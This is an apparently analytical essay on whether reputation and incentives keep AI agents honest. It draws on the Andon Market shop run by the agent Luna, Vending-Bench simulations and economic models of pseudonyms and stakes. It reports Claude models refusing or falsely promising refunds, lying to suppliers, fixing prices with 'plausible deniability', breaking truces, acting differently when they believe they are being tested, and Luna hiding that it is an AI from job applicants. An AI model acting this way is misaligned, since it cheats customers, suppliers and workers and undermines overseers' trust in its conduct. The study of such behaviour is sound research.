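The reports also conflict on what working for Luna is like. The employee who spoke to Pirate Wires called it "the easiest job I've ever had" and his supervisor "a damn near non-entity". Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that other workers found the experience "nauseating and disgusting". Luna has so few employees that these accounts are weak evidence about AI managers in general.

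### Incompetence and the employer behind the agent

Luna gained nothing by losing the rota, and no penalty can restore a file that is no longer in an agent's memory. But Luna gave a reason for withholding its identity from applicants, so a penalty for non-disclosure might have changed that decision.

Incentives can still lead an operator to fix an agent's incompetence. A company that keeps losing staff because its agent loses rotas has good reason to install a better model or memory system. But a better model may not be enough. News Anyway reported that in July, when Luna was running on the newer Claude Fable 5, an employee who had said they would be half an hour late opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna logged the incident as "no issue".

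Andon Labs gave the staff more dependable protection than Luna's competence or reputation did. The company formally employs them, guarantees their pay, and gives them the legal protections of ordinary employees. Software compares Luna's conduct with its instructions and alerts the company if Luna breaks them, and Petersson said the company would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision. In its launch post, quoted by Fortune, Andon Labs promised that "for now" nobody's livelihood would depend on an AI's judgement alone.

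Reputation would have been a weak safeguard for Andon Market's employees, because it gives an agent a reason to pay only when there is a profit worth protecting, and the shop has never made one. NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*, citing TIME, reports that the shop's balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,186 after five months. An agent that controlled the payroll of such a business, and whose only goal was to keep the remaining money, would have had a reason to skip the last wages. Luna's employees were guaranteed their pay whatever Luna did, so Andon Market can't show whether an agent would pay people if it had the choice.

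More competent agents would also be less kind in some ways. The employee kept the job as long as they did largely because Luna had lost its own rules. With a perfect memory, Luna would never lose the rota, but it would also have recorded all 17 of the employee's late arrivals. Petersson told reporters that developers are increasingly training models to be more ruthless in following goals, and he doubts that people would want to live with such models if the models had the power to fire them.

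A courier on RentAHuman has no company like Andon Labs backing her. If an agent books her and then loses its record of the booking, she has still spent $25 getting to the depot, just as if the agent had meant to cheat her. She also has the same trouble getting paid, unless the escrow releases her money without the agent's approval.

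## What do AI agents do to customers and suppliers when told to make a profit?

Luna ran one shop, with Andon Labs ready to step in. The company also runs a simulated vending business, which it can repeat with different models. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the first version. An agent started with $500, paid $2 a day to run its machine, and had to find wholesalers, order stock by email, set prices and collect the cash. The test was whether models could stay coherent through a long but simple job, and many could not. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly concluded that the business had failed, declared it closed, and then tried to contact the FBI because the $2 fee was still leaving its account.

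Vending-Bench 2 extends the job to a simulated year and adds adversarial suppliers, failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. The agent is scored only on the money it has at the end. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the scores, says the headline figure is an average over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000 in the year, several times what any model described below has made.

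Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents at the same location, each running its own vending machine. They can email each other, trade, and send money. They know that their rivals are AI agents, but human pseudonyms hide which model runs which machine. An agent can report a rival to "management". According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), every report in the July 2026 round got the same automatic reply, that it "may or may not be acted upon", and management never intervened.

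### What a refused refund costs

Whether an agent loses anything by cheating a customer depends on how the simulation generates sales. In the first version, a language model sets three numbers for each product: its normal daily sales, a reference price, and its price elasticity, which is how strongly sales respond to price. Each day the program calculates

normal sales × price effect × calendar × weather × variety

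and then adds some random noise and limits the result to the stock in the machine. The price effect falls as the price rises above the reference price, and the variety factor rewards a sensible choice of products. Nothing in the calculation depends on how the agent has behaved.

Customers first demanded refunds in Vending-Bench 2. Epoch AI describes the changes without mentioning any effect of refunds on later sales. In the Arena, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), customers almost always choose the cheapest option, which leaves them little room to avoid a seller that has cheated them. One agent, Claude Opus 5, considered whether it would be penalized for ignoring refund emails and saw no clear penalty. So refusing a refund very probably doesn't reduce an agent's later sales.

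In Vending-Bench, the informed share p in the condition δp ≥ w/v is zero, so honesty doesn't pay however patient the agent is. The benchmark therefore tests how agents treat customers when reputation is absent, and bad conduct in it isn't evidence that reputation fails to keep agents honest.

Suppose customers did remember, and a refused refund drove a customer away for good. In the July round, one drink cost the agents $1.50 wholesale and sold for as little as $2.14, a margin of 64 cents. Ignoring the discounting of future profits, a refund of $2.14 would pay only if the customer would otherwise have bought at least four more drinks. At a price of $3, two more would be enough. As Klein and Leffler's argument implies, a price war gives sellers less reason to be honest, because each customer is worth less to them.

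The simulated year also ends on a known day, whereas nobody knew which month of the parcel job would be the last. So an agent would have no commercial reason to refund anybody in the final week, even if customers remembered everything.

### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, ended its year of running a vending machine business with $8,017, while Google's Gemini 3 made $5,478 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 made $3,591, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. When a customer asked for a refund on an expired Snickers bar, Opus 4.6 agreed but then didn't pay, reasoning that "every dollar matters". Claude World, a fan site that summarises Andon Labs' findings, reports that the model's end-of-year review listed "Refund Avoidance" as a strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars.

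Promising a refund and not paying it was worse than refusing outright, because a customer waiting for the money doesn't yet know to warn others. In a market where reputation matters, this would delay the bad news, and in Shapiro's model cheating is more profitable when buyers learn of it slowly.

Opus 4.6 also lied to its suppliers. It told one that it was "a loyal customer ordering 500+ units monthly exclusively from you" and got a 40% price cut. In fact, it had bought from the supplier's competitors, and it placed only one more order with that supplier. It also claimed to have quotes of 50 to 80 cents a unit for crisps, but Andon Labs found no such quotes in the simulation.

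According to the incentive argument, the prospect of future business keeps an agent honest. In the loyalty claim, the agent instead used a false prospect of future business to get a discount. A real wholesaler could have checked part of the claim against its own order records. In the original Vending-Bench, a language model writes the suppliers' replies. If version 2 works the same way, the lie may have succeeded mainly because the model playing the supplier was easy to fool.

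In the Arena, Opus 4.6 organised a cartel to keep prices up. Inc. quotes an email in which Opus told one rival that Opus and another rival were "aligning on $2.50 for standard items" and $3.00 for water. Claude World says that Opus recruited all three competitors. Futurism reports that Opus also directed rivals to expensive suppliers, denied this some simulated months later, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to rivals who badly needed stock.

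### Opus 4.8 and Fable 5

Andon Labs found similar conduct in two later Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. In May 2026, it reported that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, but it could find no instance of the deception or attempts to control rivals that it had seen before. In one run, Opus 4.8 raised the price of its main drinks by about 34% under an agreement with two other agents. It also threatened a price war against agents that charged less than the agreed price.

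Less reassuringly, when Opus 4.8 turned down a chance to collude, it usually seemed to be avoiding the consequences. It called one proposal "risky and probably against the rules". Elsewhere it noted that agents could report each other for unfair behaviour, decided that the rules did not clearly forbid price coordination, and went ahead. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had refused to collude because "ethics and integrity matter more". Opus 4.8's restraint seems to depend on incentives, so a working penalty could improve its behaviour, but the behaviour may get worse once the model learns that management never acts.

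Opus 4.8 also made much less money than its predecessors, and some of the gap may well come from honesty. Opus 4.7 got suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and false claims of better offers can help with that. But Opus 4.8 also made mistakes that a more competent honest agent would avoid. It left its machine half empty, priced its Coke well above its rivals', and sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. In one run, it paid more than $9,000 for a "membership".

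Some of the old conduct returned with Claude Fable 5 in June. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the model lied to a supplier about a competing quote and planned to turn a rival into a dependent wholesale customer whose prices it could dictate. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did.

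Five runs are few, so Andon Labs also compared the two Claude models in other internal business simulations. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With samples this small, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about one time in ten if the models were equally inclined to form cartels. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude. But even relative to its total emails, it sent more than twice as many about coordinating prices as Opus 4.8 did.

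Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing it as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". It refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. The company speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect an act, not on how much harm it does. If so, that is bad for customers, who often can't tell that a price is fixed or that a seller invented a quote.

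Despite all this, Fable 5 made less money than GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena, and less than Opus 4.7 in the solo test.

### Opus 5 and the $11,182

Claude Opus 5 followed in July 2026. It averaged a balance of $11,182 over five solo runs of Vending-Bench 2, according to TechFeed's summary of a RuntimeWire report. In the Arena, where agents compete, GPT-5.6 Sol came first with about $7,400, Opus 5 second with about $7,000, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 third with about $3,200. TechRepublic, which also reports that Opus 5 broke agreements with rival agents, mistakenly describes the $11,182 as a record for competitive operation.

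TechFeed's version is almost certainly right. TechRepublic itself reports that GPT-5.6 Sol won the Arena, which is hard to reconcile with Opus 5 setting a record there. Opus 5 could only break truces when it had rivals, so the broken truces happened in the Arena, which it lost, and didn't produce the record.

At the start of the July round, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for the $1.50 drink and immediately charged $2.14 itself. Opus 5 accused it of manipulation and matched the cut, and Sol asked management to punish Opus 5. Opus 5 then suggested that each agent sell different products. It turned down one proposed minimum price because it might violate the Sherman Act, the American law against cartels, although dividing up the products could violate the same law. Later it offered a truce in the price war while planning in its private reasoning to keep undercutting on the most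 profitable items.

Andon Labs found that, across all the runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. After breaking an agreement with Kimi K3, Opus 5 said nothing for a week, during which Kimi K3 lost business to both rivals. Opus 5 broke these truces even though, unlike with customers, its record could have mattered. The same few agents dealt with each other all year, and each could remember who had cheated it.

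The broken truces, however, are a poor measure of how the agents treated customers, to whom the refunds matter more. A truce in a price war is an agreement to charge customers more, so a seller that secretly undercuts it deceives its rivals but gives customers a lower price. Reputation among sellers can even hurt customers by helping a cartel hold together. Employers could use the same kind of agreement to keep wages down.

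Unlike Opus 4.6, Opus 5 did not falsely promise refunds, but it mostly ignored the complaints. Over six Arena runs it paid customers $8.54 in total, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. Sol's refunds averaged about $109 a run, or 1.5% of its final balance if the balances TechFeed gives are typical of those runs. Matching Sol's refunds would have cost Opus 5 about $108 more a run. That is too little to explain why one agent beat another, but an agent that cared only about profit would still have kept the money.

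Anthropic had said when it launched Opus 5 that the model showed the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour of its recent models, based on tests in its standard auditing environments. Both findings can be true, because a model may be honest in most settings and still behave badly in the Arena, which combined a profit target, rivals, and a management that never acted.

### Same incentives, different conduct

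Results from different months can only be compared roughly, because the agents' rivals changed and Andon Labs may have adjusted the simulation. Comparisons within one round are more reliable. The three models in the June round could all make the same offers and faced the same customers, but one proposed cartels, one joined them, and one refused. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol paid about 77 times as much in refunds as Opus 5.

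If refunds bring no later sales, profit doesn't explain why Sol paid them. Sol may have wrongly predicted a penalty, or customers may have complained to it more often. More likely, its training gave it a stronger habit of paying what it owes. An agent's behavior therefore depends on its training as well as on what is profitable, and training matters most in dealings where cheating carries no penalty.

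This counts against the pure form of the incentive argument, according to which we needn't care much about what agents want. But habits learned in training aren't a dependable substitute for incentives either. Successive Claude models first refused cartels on ethical grounds, then organised them, then joined them less often, then proposed them again. A customer can't easily know which version runs the machine she is using, and an operator can replace that version overnight.

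The goal in the prompt matters too. Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to other models in Perrault and Wilder's experiment, but its predecessor, Fable 5, planned to trap a competitor in a dependent relationship when it worked as a vending agent. The versions differ and the tests were very different, but only the vending agent was competing for business. Operators can also add limits to the goal. TechRepublic cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, which tests AI agents that manage other AI agents. A clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst escalation in every model tested, but such an instruction helps customers only if the operator chooses to give it.

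### Did the agents know it was a simulation?

The agents often realised that they weren't dealing with real people. Fable 5 reasoned that it "could reasonably skip" a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. People who rob shopkeepers in a video game don't usually rob real ones, and an agent could draw the same distinction.

Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs replies that nobody has established that models can reliably tell a test from real business. An agent that cheats only when it believes it is in a simulation will cheat real customers whenever it mistakes them for simulated ones, and emails from the two may look much alike.

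The agents also gave different reasons for their behavior. Fable 5's excuse was that the customers weren't real, which would not apply in a real shop. Opus 5 said it ignored refund emails because doing so saved money and carried no clear penalty. That could be just as true for a real seller whose customers don't know each other. Stated reasons are imperfect evidence of what drives a model, but these suggest that the two models might treat real customers differently.

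Knowing that it is in a simulation can also make an agent behave better. Opus 4.8 sometimes wondered what punishments the designers might have programmed, and avoided collusion because of this. So we can't assume that the simulated figures overstate how badly agents would behave outside simulations.

Some evidence from real customers points towards generosity. Anthropic had a Claude agent called Claudius run a real shop, where it handed out discounts indiscriminately and gave away too many items. Anthropic then added a second agent, Seymour, as chief executive, with rules such as a minimum margin of 50%. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but the number of refunds tripled. Seymour refused more than a hundred requests to treat a customer leniently, but approved roughly 89% of them overall.

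Claudius is only roughly comparable with the Arena, because it had no rival trying to undercut it, its customers could bargain with it directly, and the models differed from those in the 2026 simulations. But the experiment shows that an agent told to run a business doesn't necessarily exploit its customers, and that even a manager added to enforce discipline may be lenient with them. Luna, which also dealt with real people, was less scrupulous when it kept applicants from learning that it was an AI.

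### Training a model to win

Incentives can also shape an agent's conduct through its training, because developers train models by rewarding success. *AutoVend* (2026) observes that benchmarks score seller agents mainly on their accumulated economic outcome. A developer that trained a model to do well on such a benchmark would reward it for every refund it got away with refusing.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when language models are trained to win over an audience. They had models write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Other language models played members of the public and chose between competing messages. El and Zou then trained the writing models on this feedback.

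The trained models won more often but became less honest, despite instructions to stay truthful. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. In the election task, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

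These are percentage increases, so even a very large one may describe a small number of posts if the behaviour was rare to begin with. The audience was also made up of language models, which may fall for different claims than people do. Still, the incentive argument would predict an increase in a market without reputation. Training rewarded persuasion and did not penalize dishonesty, and the audience chose once, based on the message, with no chance to use the product or discover the lie.

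The danger for real customers is that a model keeps such habits after training. An agent trained against buyers who never discover its exaggerations may also exaggerate to buyers who will, even when this loses its operator their business. Market incentives can't shape that agent once it is trained, though they may lead the operator to buy a different one. Conversely, training agents against customers who remember and leave might make honesty a habit that lasts even in one-off sales, where it isn't profitable, but El and Zou did not test this.

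### When others can see the record

Experiments that give agents a reputation have had mixed results. In Perrault and Wilder's economy, GPT-5.6 Sol cooperated more when it was observed, but Fable 5.1 hardly changed. In the simulated expert markets, repeated dealing did little to restrain dishonest sellers because their customers didn't punish them.

The agents in the Arena also dealt with each other repeatedly, and at least one of them did protest. Sol complained to management about Opus 5, although Sol had been the first to undercut the price it had proposed.

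All three settings had language models on both sides. Human customers might punish a cheat more reliably, as many of the workers on Mechanical Turk did, or they might not bother when the purchase is as small as a $2.50 chocolate bar. These experiments don't show how agents respond to having a reputation among people.

Andon Labs could test whether Opus 5 refuses refunds because refusing is profitable. In its simulation, it could run the same model with and without a rule that each refused refund reduces later sales by a set amount. If Opus 5 started paying refunds when they became profitable, its earlier refusals would look like a response to incentives. If it kept refusing, the problem would lie in the model. The company could then run a similar test with people. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies,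 where agents set the prices and choose the stock. Customers there already ask the agents for products on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Making complaints public at some machines and private at others would show whether an agent treats people better when their colleagues can see how it treated them.

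## What if an agent can leave or change its name?

A vending machine in an office stays where its customers can find it, but an agent that hires people through a website can close its account and open another under a new name. The condition for honest dealing, δp ≥ w/v, assumed that it couldn't. After such an identity reset, couriers who check the agent's record find nothing bad.

### The price of a new name

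Suppose a new name costs the agent k dollars and couriers trust it as much as an old one. An agent that defaults every month keeps the whole $50 each time and buys a new name before the next job. In today's dollars, its stream is worth

v + δ(v − k) + δ²(v − k) + … = (v − δk) / (1 − δ)

An honest agent's stream is still worth (v − w) / (1 − δ), so honesty pays only when

δk ≥ w

The informed share p no longer matters, because checking a blank record reveals nothing. Patience hardly helps either. A patient agent with a permanent name has a long future to lose by cheating, but one that can change its name loses only the price of a new one. Even the most patient agent therefore cheats on a $40 wage unless a new name costs at least $40, and many online accounts are free.

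Real workers don't trust new names that much. On Mechanical Turk, unrated accounts recruited workers at about two thirds the rate of well-rated ones. If an agent with a new name finds a courier in only two months out of three, defaulting every time earns it an average of $33.33 a month before the cost of names, compared with $10 for a well-rated honest agent. A very patient agent that bought a new name every month would stay honest if each one cost at least about $23. But if it buys a new name only after each default, it makes (2/3)(50 − k) a month, where k is the price of a name, and a name has to cost at least $35 to keep it honest.

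Even if new names were free, agents would stay honest if couriers distrusted newcomers enough. A very patient agent stays honest when a new name attracts couriers at no more than a fifth of the rate of an established one, because a fifth of the $50 that cheating earns is $10, the same as honesty earns. But an honest newcomer would face the same suspicion and wait five months, on average, for its first courier.

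### Who pays for distrust

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (1999) asked how much of this cost a community can avoid. In their model, a large population pairs off at random each period to play a prisoner's dilemma. Both players get 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 2, and the victim loses 1. A fraction α of the players leave each period, and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up the history of every name, but a player can freely take a new name and then looks exactly like a newcomer.

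If names were permanent, players could cooperate fully by cheating only those who broke the rules in the previous period. This fails if players can change names freely, because a cheater can return as a newcomer. Players could instead all stop cooperating permanently as soon as anyone cheats. That gives each player a reason to cooperate, but one malicious player or typing error ends cooperation for everyone.

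One rule that still works when players make mistakes is that newcomers "pay their dues". Established players cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers cooperate anyway, because that is how they become established. A player who cheats and changes names has to go through this again. By the paper's formulas, if a tenth of the players leave each period, established players need to cheat newcomers about 58% of the time, and the population loses about 5% of what full cooperation would give it. If a quarter leave each period, the loss is about 14%. Operators create many agents for a single job, so turnover among agents could be high.

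Friedman and Resnick prove that when the population is large and mistakes are rare but do occur, no equilibrium does appreciably better than this. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, cite the proof as showing that cooperation collapses when agents can freely change names. That overstates the result. Friedman and Resnick conclude that people can sustain "quite a lot" of cooperation with positive reputations alone.

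However, dues deter defaults only if they reduce what a newcomer earns. Suppose couriers make every new agent pay in advance for its first six jobs and then trust it. An agent that behaves for six months and defaults in the seventh earns the same as an honest agent for the first six months and $40 more in the seventh. The probation makes its defaults less frequent, but they are still profitable. To remove the gain, the dues must leave a newcomer at least $40 worse off than an established agent, for instance by making it pay its first courier $80 in advance. An honest newcomer then loses $30 on its first job and doesn't break even until its fourth.

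A fee for each name has the same effect and harms the same people. As Friedman and Resnick point out, money matters more to some people than to others, so a fee that deters the rich will keep out some of the poor. A $40 fee would exclude someone who would gain $10 from having one parcel collected, but it would do little to stop an agent that plans to default on a $400 job.

Some rating systems don't penalize newcomers. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulates a job market where an agent without a record starts with the average rating in its community. This helps honest newcomers, but if agents could freely change their names in such a market, any agent whose rating had fallen below average would gain by starting again under a new name.

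### When a good name raises the temptation

In the pickup example, the agent never has access to more than one $40 wage at a time, however good its reputation. Other agents will hold more of other people's money as their reputation improves. Federico Gatta, Manuel Naviglio and Francesco Tarantelli model such an agent in *Tempting the Agent*.

The agent's reputation has two parts, each between 0 and 1. The level, F, is its average rating. The maturity, M, measures how much recent evidence supports that rating, since a five-star average means less from three customers than from three thousand. F and M determine v(F, M), the volume of business that people entrust to the agent in a period, as distinct from the $50 value of a parcel. The volume rises with both F and M and is zero if either is zero.

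In each period, the agent either continues honestly or defaults. If it continues, it earns a fee f on each dollar of volume and chooses how much to spend on quality, which improves its later ratings. If it defaults, it takes a share θ of the volume, larger than f, but then pays a reset cost, forfeits any deposited stake, and starts the next period with a poor reputation. The agent compares the value of each choice, including its future consequences, and Gatta and colleagues define the temptation to default as the value of defaulting minus the value of continuing.

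A better reputation increases both values, because the agent has more future fees to lose and more money to take. Which effect is larger is easiest to see when reputation changes very slowly and the agent has no stake. An honest agent can then expect to earn f × v(F, M) in every period, which is worth f × v(F, M) / (1 − δ) today. Defaulting brings in θ × v(F, M) immediately, less a fixed reset cost, plus the small value of starting over. Temptation therefore grows with reputation when

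θ > f / (1 − δ)

that is, when taking a dollar of business once is worth more than earning fees on it forever.

In the baseline numbers of Gatta and colleagues, the agent earns 6% of the volume and can steal 70%. To put this in dollars, suppose that people entrust at most $1,000 a period to any agent. The reset cost is then $50, and an agent that starts over handles $10 a period. The formula gives these values:

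| Volume per period | Honesty (δ = 0.9) | Default (δ = 0.9) | Honesty (δ = 0.95) | Default (δ = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $120 | $95 | $240 | $101 |
| $800 | $480 | $515 | $960 | $521 |

When δ is 0.9, the $50 reset cost is enough to keep the smaller agent honest but matters little to the larger one. The agent behaves well until its volume reaches about $446, and then it takes the money. When δ is 0.95, each extra dollar of business makes honesty more attractive. The effect of extra business changes direction at a δ of about 0.914. Customers who can't observe an agent's patience will hand more money to one with a long and excellent record, and if its δ is below 0.914, that extra money eventually makes default worthwhile.

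This calculation treats reputation as almost fixed. Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model by computer. When each new signal moved an agent's reputation a thousandth of the way toward that signal, the boundary between honesty and default almost matched the simple formula. As they increased that step to a fifth, the match got worse, and at some reputation levels temptation no longer rose with reputation.

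They also compared forcing an agent that defaults to start again under a new name with letting it keep its old name and take a bad rating. Forcing a restart generally left fewer reputations at which default was the better choice, because an agent that keeps its name also keeps its long record. Making new names hard to get therefore isn't enough to prevent default. If one bad rating barely affects a long record, the agent can default without leaving.

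### Stakes

A stake is money that an agent deposits in advance and loses if someone establishes that it defaulted. In the parcel pickup, a $40 stake would remove the gain from default even if the agent never hired anyone again. An honest agent gets the money back, so somebody who wants a single parcel collected would find a stake easier to bear than a $40 name fee, if they have $40 to spare.

Stakes can be much smaller than this when the agent also has a reputation to lose. In the dollar example with δ at 0.9, a stake of 10% of the volume would keep the agent honest at every level of reputation, if tying up the money costs 3% of the stake each period. In the full computer solution, a large enough stake could also eliminate default.

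Honest agents pay for this protection. A cheat loses each staked dollar once, while an honest agent gives up whatever that dollar could have earned elsewhere in every period. If the dollar could have earned 7.5% a period and δ is 0.95, the honest agent's loss is worth $1.50 today, compared with the cheat's $1. In that case, raising the stake can make default more tempting to an agent with a very good reputation. Gatta and colleagues show that, when reputation changes very slowly, raising the stake doesn't turn any honest agent into a cheat as long as holding the stake costs the agent less than it earns in fees. They leave open what happens if it costs more.

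Stakes can also reduce the quality of honest work. An agent that must deposit more keeps less of the extra income that good ratings bring, so it has less reason to earn them. In the model, a larger stake never increases the effort of an agent that is always honest, and may lower it. A higher rating has a similar effect, because the agent has less to gain from improving further. A more mature record, however, encourages effort. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents default.

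The model simplifies real markets by assuming that ratings are never false or due to bad luck, that an agent has one name at a time, and that an agent that defaults always loses its stake. In practice, somebody has to decide whether the agent defaulted. For Friedman and Resnick, the advantage of entry fees over deposits was that a fee needs no central authority to judge anyone's conduct. The model's numbers are illustrative, and Gatta and colleagues say that a next step is to compare the model with data from real agent markets.

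### The last job

An agent that cares only about its own future business has no reason to protect its reputation once that business ends. This can happen when its operator is about to shut it down or replace it, or when it has finished the task it was hiring for. On its last job, δ is zero, so it defaults no matter how well informed the couriers are.

If everybody knows which job is the last, the problem spreads backwards. Suppose an agent needs twelve parcels collected, one a month, and every courier knows it. The agent would default in December, so no courier takes the December job. The agent then has no later job to lose in November, so it would default then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month, so no courier collects any parcels. Economists call this backward unravelling.

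It depends on couriers knowing the date. Suppose only the agent knows it, and couriers keep trusting a clean record. Paying in November costs the agent $40 and keeps every courier willing to work in December, when it can default and keep the full $50. If it defaults in November, it has only a 1 − p chance of finding a courier in December. Paying is worthwhile if δp × 50 is at least 40, which is the original condition. An agent that meets this condition pays the first eleven couriers and cheats the twelfth. Couriers need a 62.5% chance of payment, so it makes sense for them to accept a job as long as the chance that it is the agent's last is no more than 37.5%. That chance is close to 100% for an agent that exists to complete one errand.

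Uncertainty about an agent's motives can also give it a reason to treat people well. If some agents pay out of habit, as GPT-5.6 Sol may have done when it refunded customers, a selfish agent can gain by passing for one of them until late in the year. Friedman and Resnick cite 1982 work by David Kreps and colleagues on how a few unusual players can dramatically change the possible outcomes of a repeated game.

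A more dependable remedy is to rely on someone who will still be around after the agent is gone, such as its operator. An operator that will hire couriers under the same business name next year loses if any of its agents fails to pay one in December. The operator's δ then matters instead of the agent's, but only if the operator gets the agent to act on the operator's interests. An agent told to spend as little as possible by 31 December may ignore next year. The developer will usually be around longer than either, but one unpaid courier does it almost no harm.

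An agent might also care about its successors, as GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to care about models close to itself in Perrault and Wilder's experiment. An agent that regards next year's copy as itself has a future to protect even on its last day. Hu and colleagues describe experiments by Douglas and colleagues that varied what a model took itself to be, such as a single running instance, its weights or a persona. Changing this altered the model's behaviour as much as changing its goals did.

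### What a reputation attaches to

A courier who reads that an agent paid its last hundred couriers wants to know whether she will be dealing with the same agent. Hu and colleagues list what determines an agent's behavior: the model's weights, the software that runs it, its prompt, its memory, the tools it can use, and its current context. An operator can change most of these overnight without changing the agent's name.

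Hu and colleagues describe three ways to exploit this. An operator can build a good record with a careful model, then swap in a ruthless one. An operator can also abandon a name with a bad record and run the same agent under another. Or someone can copy a trusted agent, alter the copy, and benefit from its resemblance to the original.

A courier learns little from a record of one running instance, because the instance may last an hour and its operator can wipe its memory. A record of the model version should be more informative, given how differently GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 treated customers in the same simulated market. But many operators run the same version with different prompts, and Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 index of AI agents in which most relied on three model families. If a thousand operators share a record equally, one that tells its agent to cheat bears about a thousandth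 of the damage, so the shared record gives it hardly any reason to be honest. The developer bears the damage to the whole record, but it doesn't decide whether this courier gets her $40.

The operator decides how its agents behave, or at least writes their instructions. It also keeps the money and can outlast any of its agents, so a record of the operator's conduct comes closest to what the incentive argument requires. An operator that switches to a worse model damages its own reputation.

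Hu and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that reputation is structurally inapplicable to agents built on language models, partly because a model with fixed weights neither suffers from punishment nor learns from it. But the incentive argument doesn't require either. An agent that can't learn from experience can still work out that it will lose couriers if it defaults, and if it fails to work this out, an operator who sees couriers refusing can replace it.

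They accept that the operators of today's services can bear the consequences of what their agents do. They expect this to become harder as agents delegate to other agents, and impossible for agents with no human owner. Their pessimism about ownerless agents seems justified, because if an agent pays its own server bills from an anonymous wallet, there is no one else to hold responsible for what it does.

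### Public registries

The most detailed evidence on public records for agents comes from ERC-8004, a standard for Ethereum and similar blockchains (shared ledgers that no single company controls). It went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. One registry gives each agent an identity, a second collects ratings from its clients, and a third is meant to record independent checks of its work. Anyone can register an agent without proving who they are.

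In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every agent registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May. They found more than 170,000 registered agents, most of them placeholders. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file and at least one live service, roughly 12,000 agents in total. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a second study, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, that also found many registrations and little activity.

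The ratings were worse. Xiong and colleagues flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as Sybils, fake identities that appear to act in coordination. After they removed those reviewers' ratings, 15.8% of rated agents on Ethereum, 77.9% on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8% on Base had no valid ratings left. The registry prevents an agent's registered controllers from rating it, but a controller can open another wallet and rate the agent from there.

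The median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two chains. If an agent can make a new name look established for a few cents, distrust of newcomers no longer deters it from defaulting to gain $40, but still burdens honest newcomers who won't buy ratings.

The third registry was supposed to provide stronger evidence, for instance by having validators repeat a job with their own money at stake. Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of it on the main networks. The specification on Ethereum Improvement Proposals defines only an interface for such checks, so others have to build the checks themselves.

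ERC-8004 identities are also tokens that owners can sell. This could reduce the last-job problem, because an owner who plans to sell a name has a reason to keep its record good until the sale. But the buyer gets a record it didn't earn and may use it to cheat. In *ERC-8004*, a discussion thread about the standard, one commenter raised a related objection that someone who buys a trading agent with a perfect score may get much worse results from it than the previous owner did.

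*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, would link an agent's registrations on several blockchains to one account. Penalties would stay with the account even if its owner unlinked the registration that incurred them, but good ratings would count only while the registration stayed linked. This would make it harder to escape a bad record by moving between chains. The owner could still open a second account unless something limited each person to one.

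### Tying names to people

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* recommends an identity that links an agent's operator, software version, wallet, permitted tasks and past behaviour. Hu and colleagues review several related proposals. Chan and colleagues suggest lasting identifiers, like aircraft tail numbers, that would carry the deployer's identity and a history of incidents. "Know Your Agent" schemes would copy the identity checks that banks make on customers. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose an "algorithmic corporation", a legal entity that AI systems run and people own.

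Hu and colleagues object to the comparison with aircraft tail numbers because an operator can replace a model unnoticed, which can't be done with an aircraft. They want a cryptographic link between an agent's name and its configuration, so that any change to its model, prompt, tools or memory triggers a new evaluation and resets its reputation. That would expose a swapped model. But an agent's memory may change with every job, so under a strict version of the rule no agent could build up a reputation. How large a change should count is still an open question.

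If each name belongs to an identified person, starting over under a new one becomes difficult, because few people can obtain a second legal identity. But tying names to people could expose what their agents buy and whom they hire. Someone whose agent orders medicine or looks for a carer may not want that linked to her legal name. Identity checks also take time and documents, which is a bigger burden for a person with a single errand than for a delivery company.

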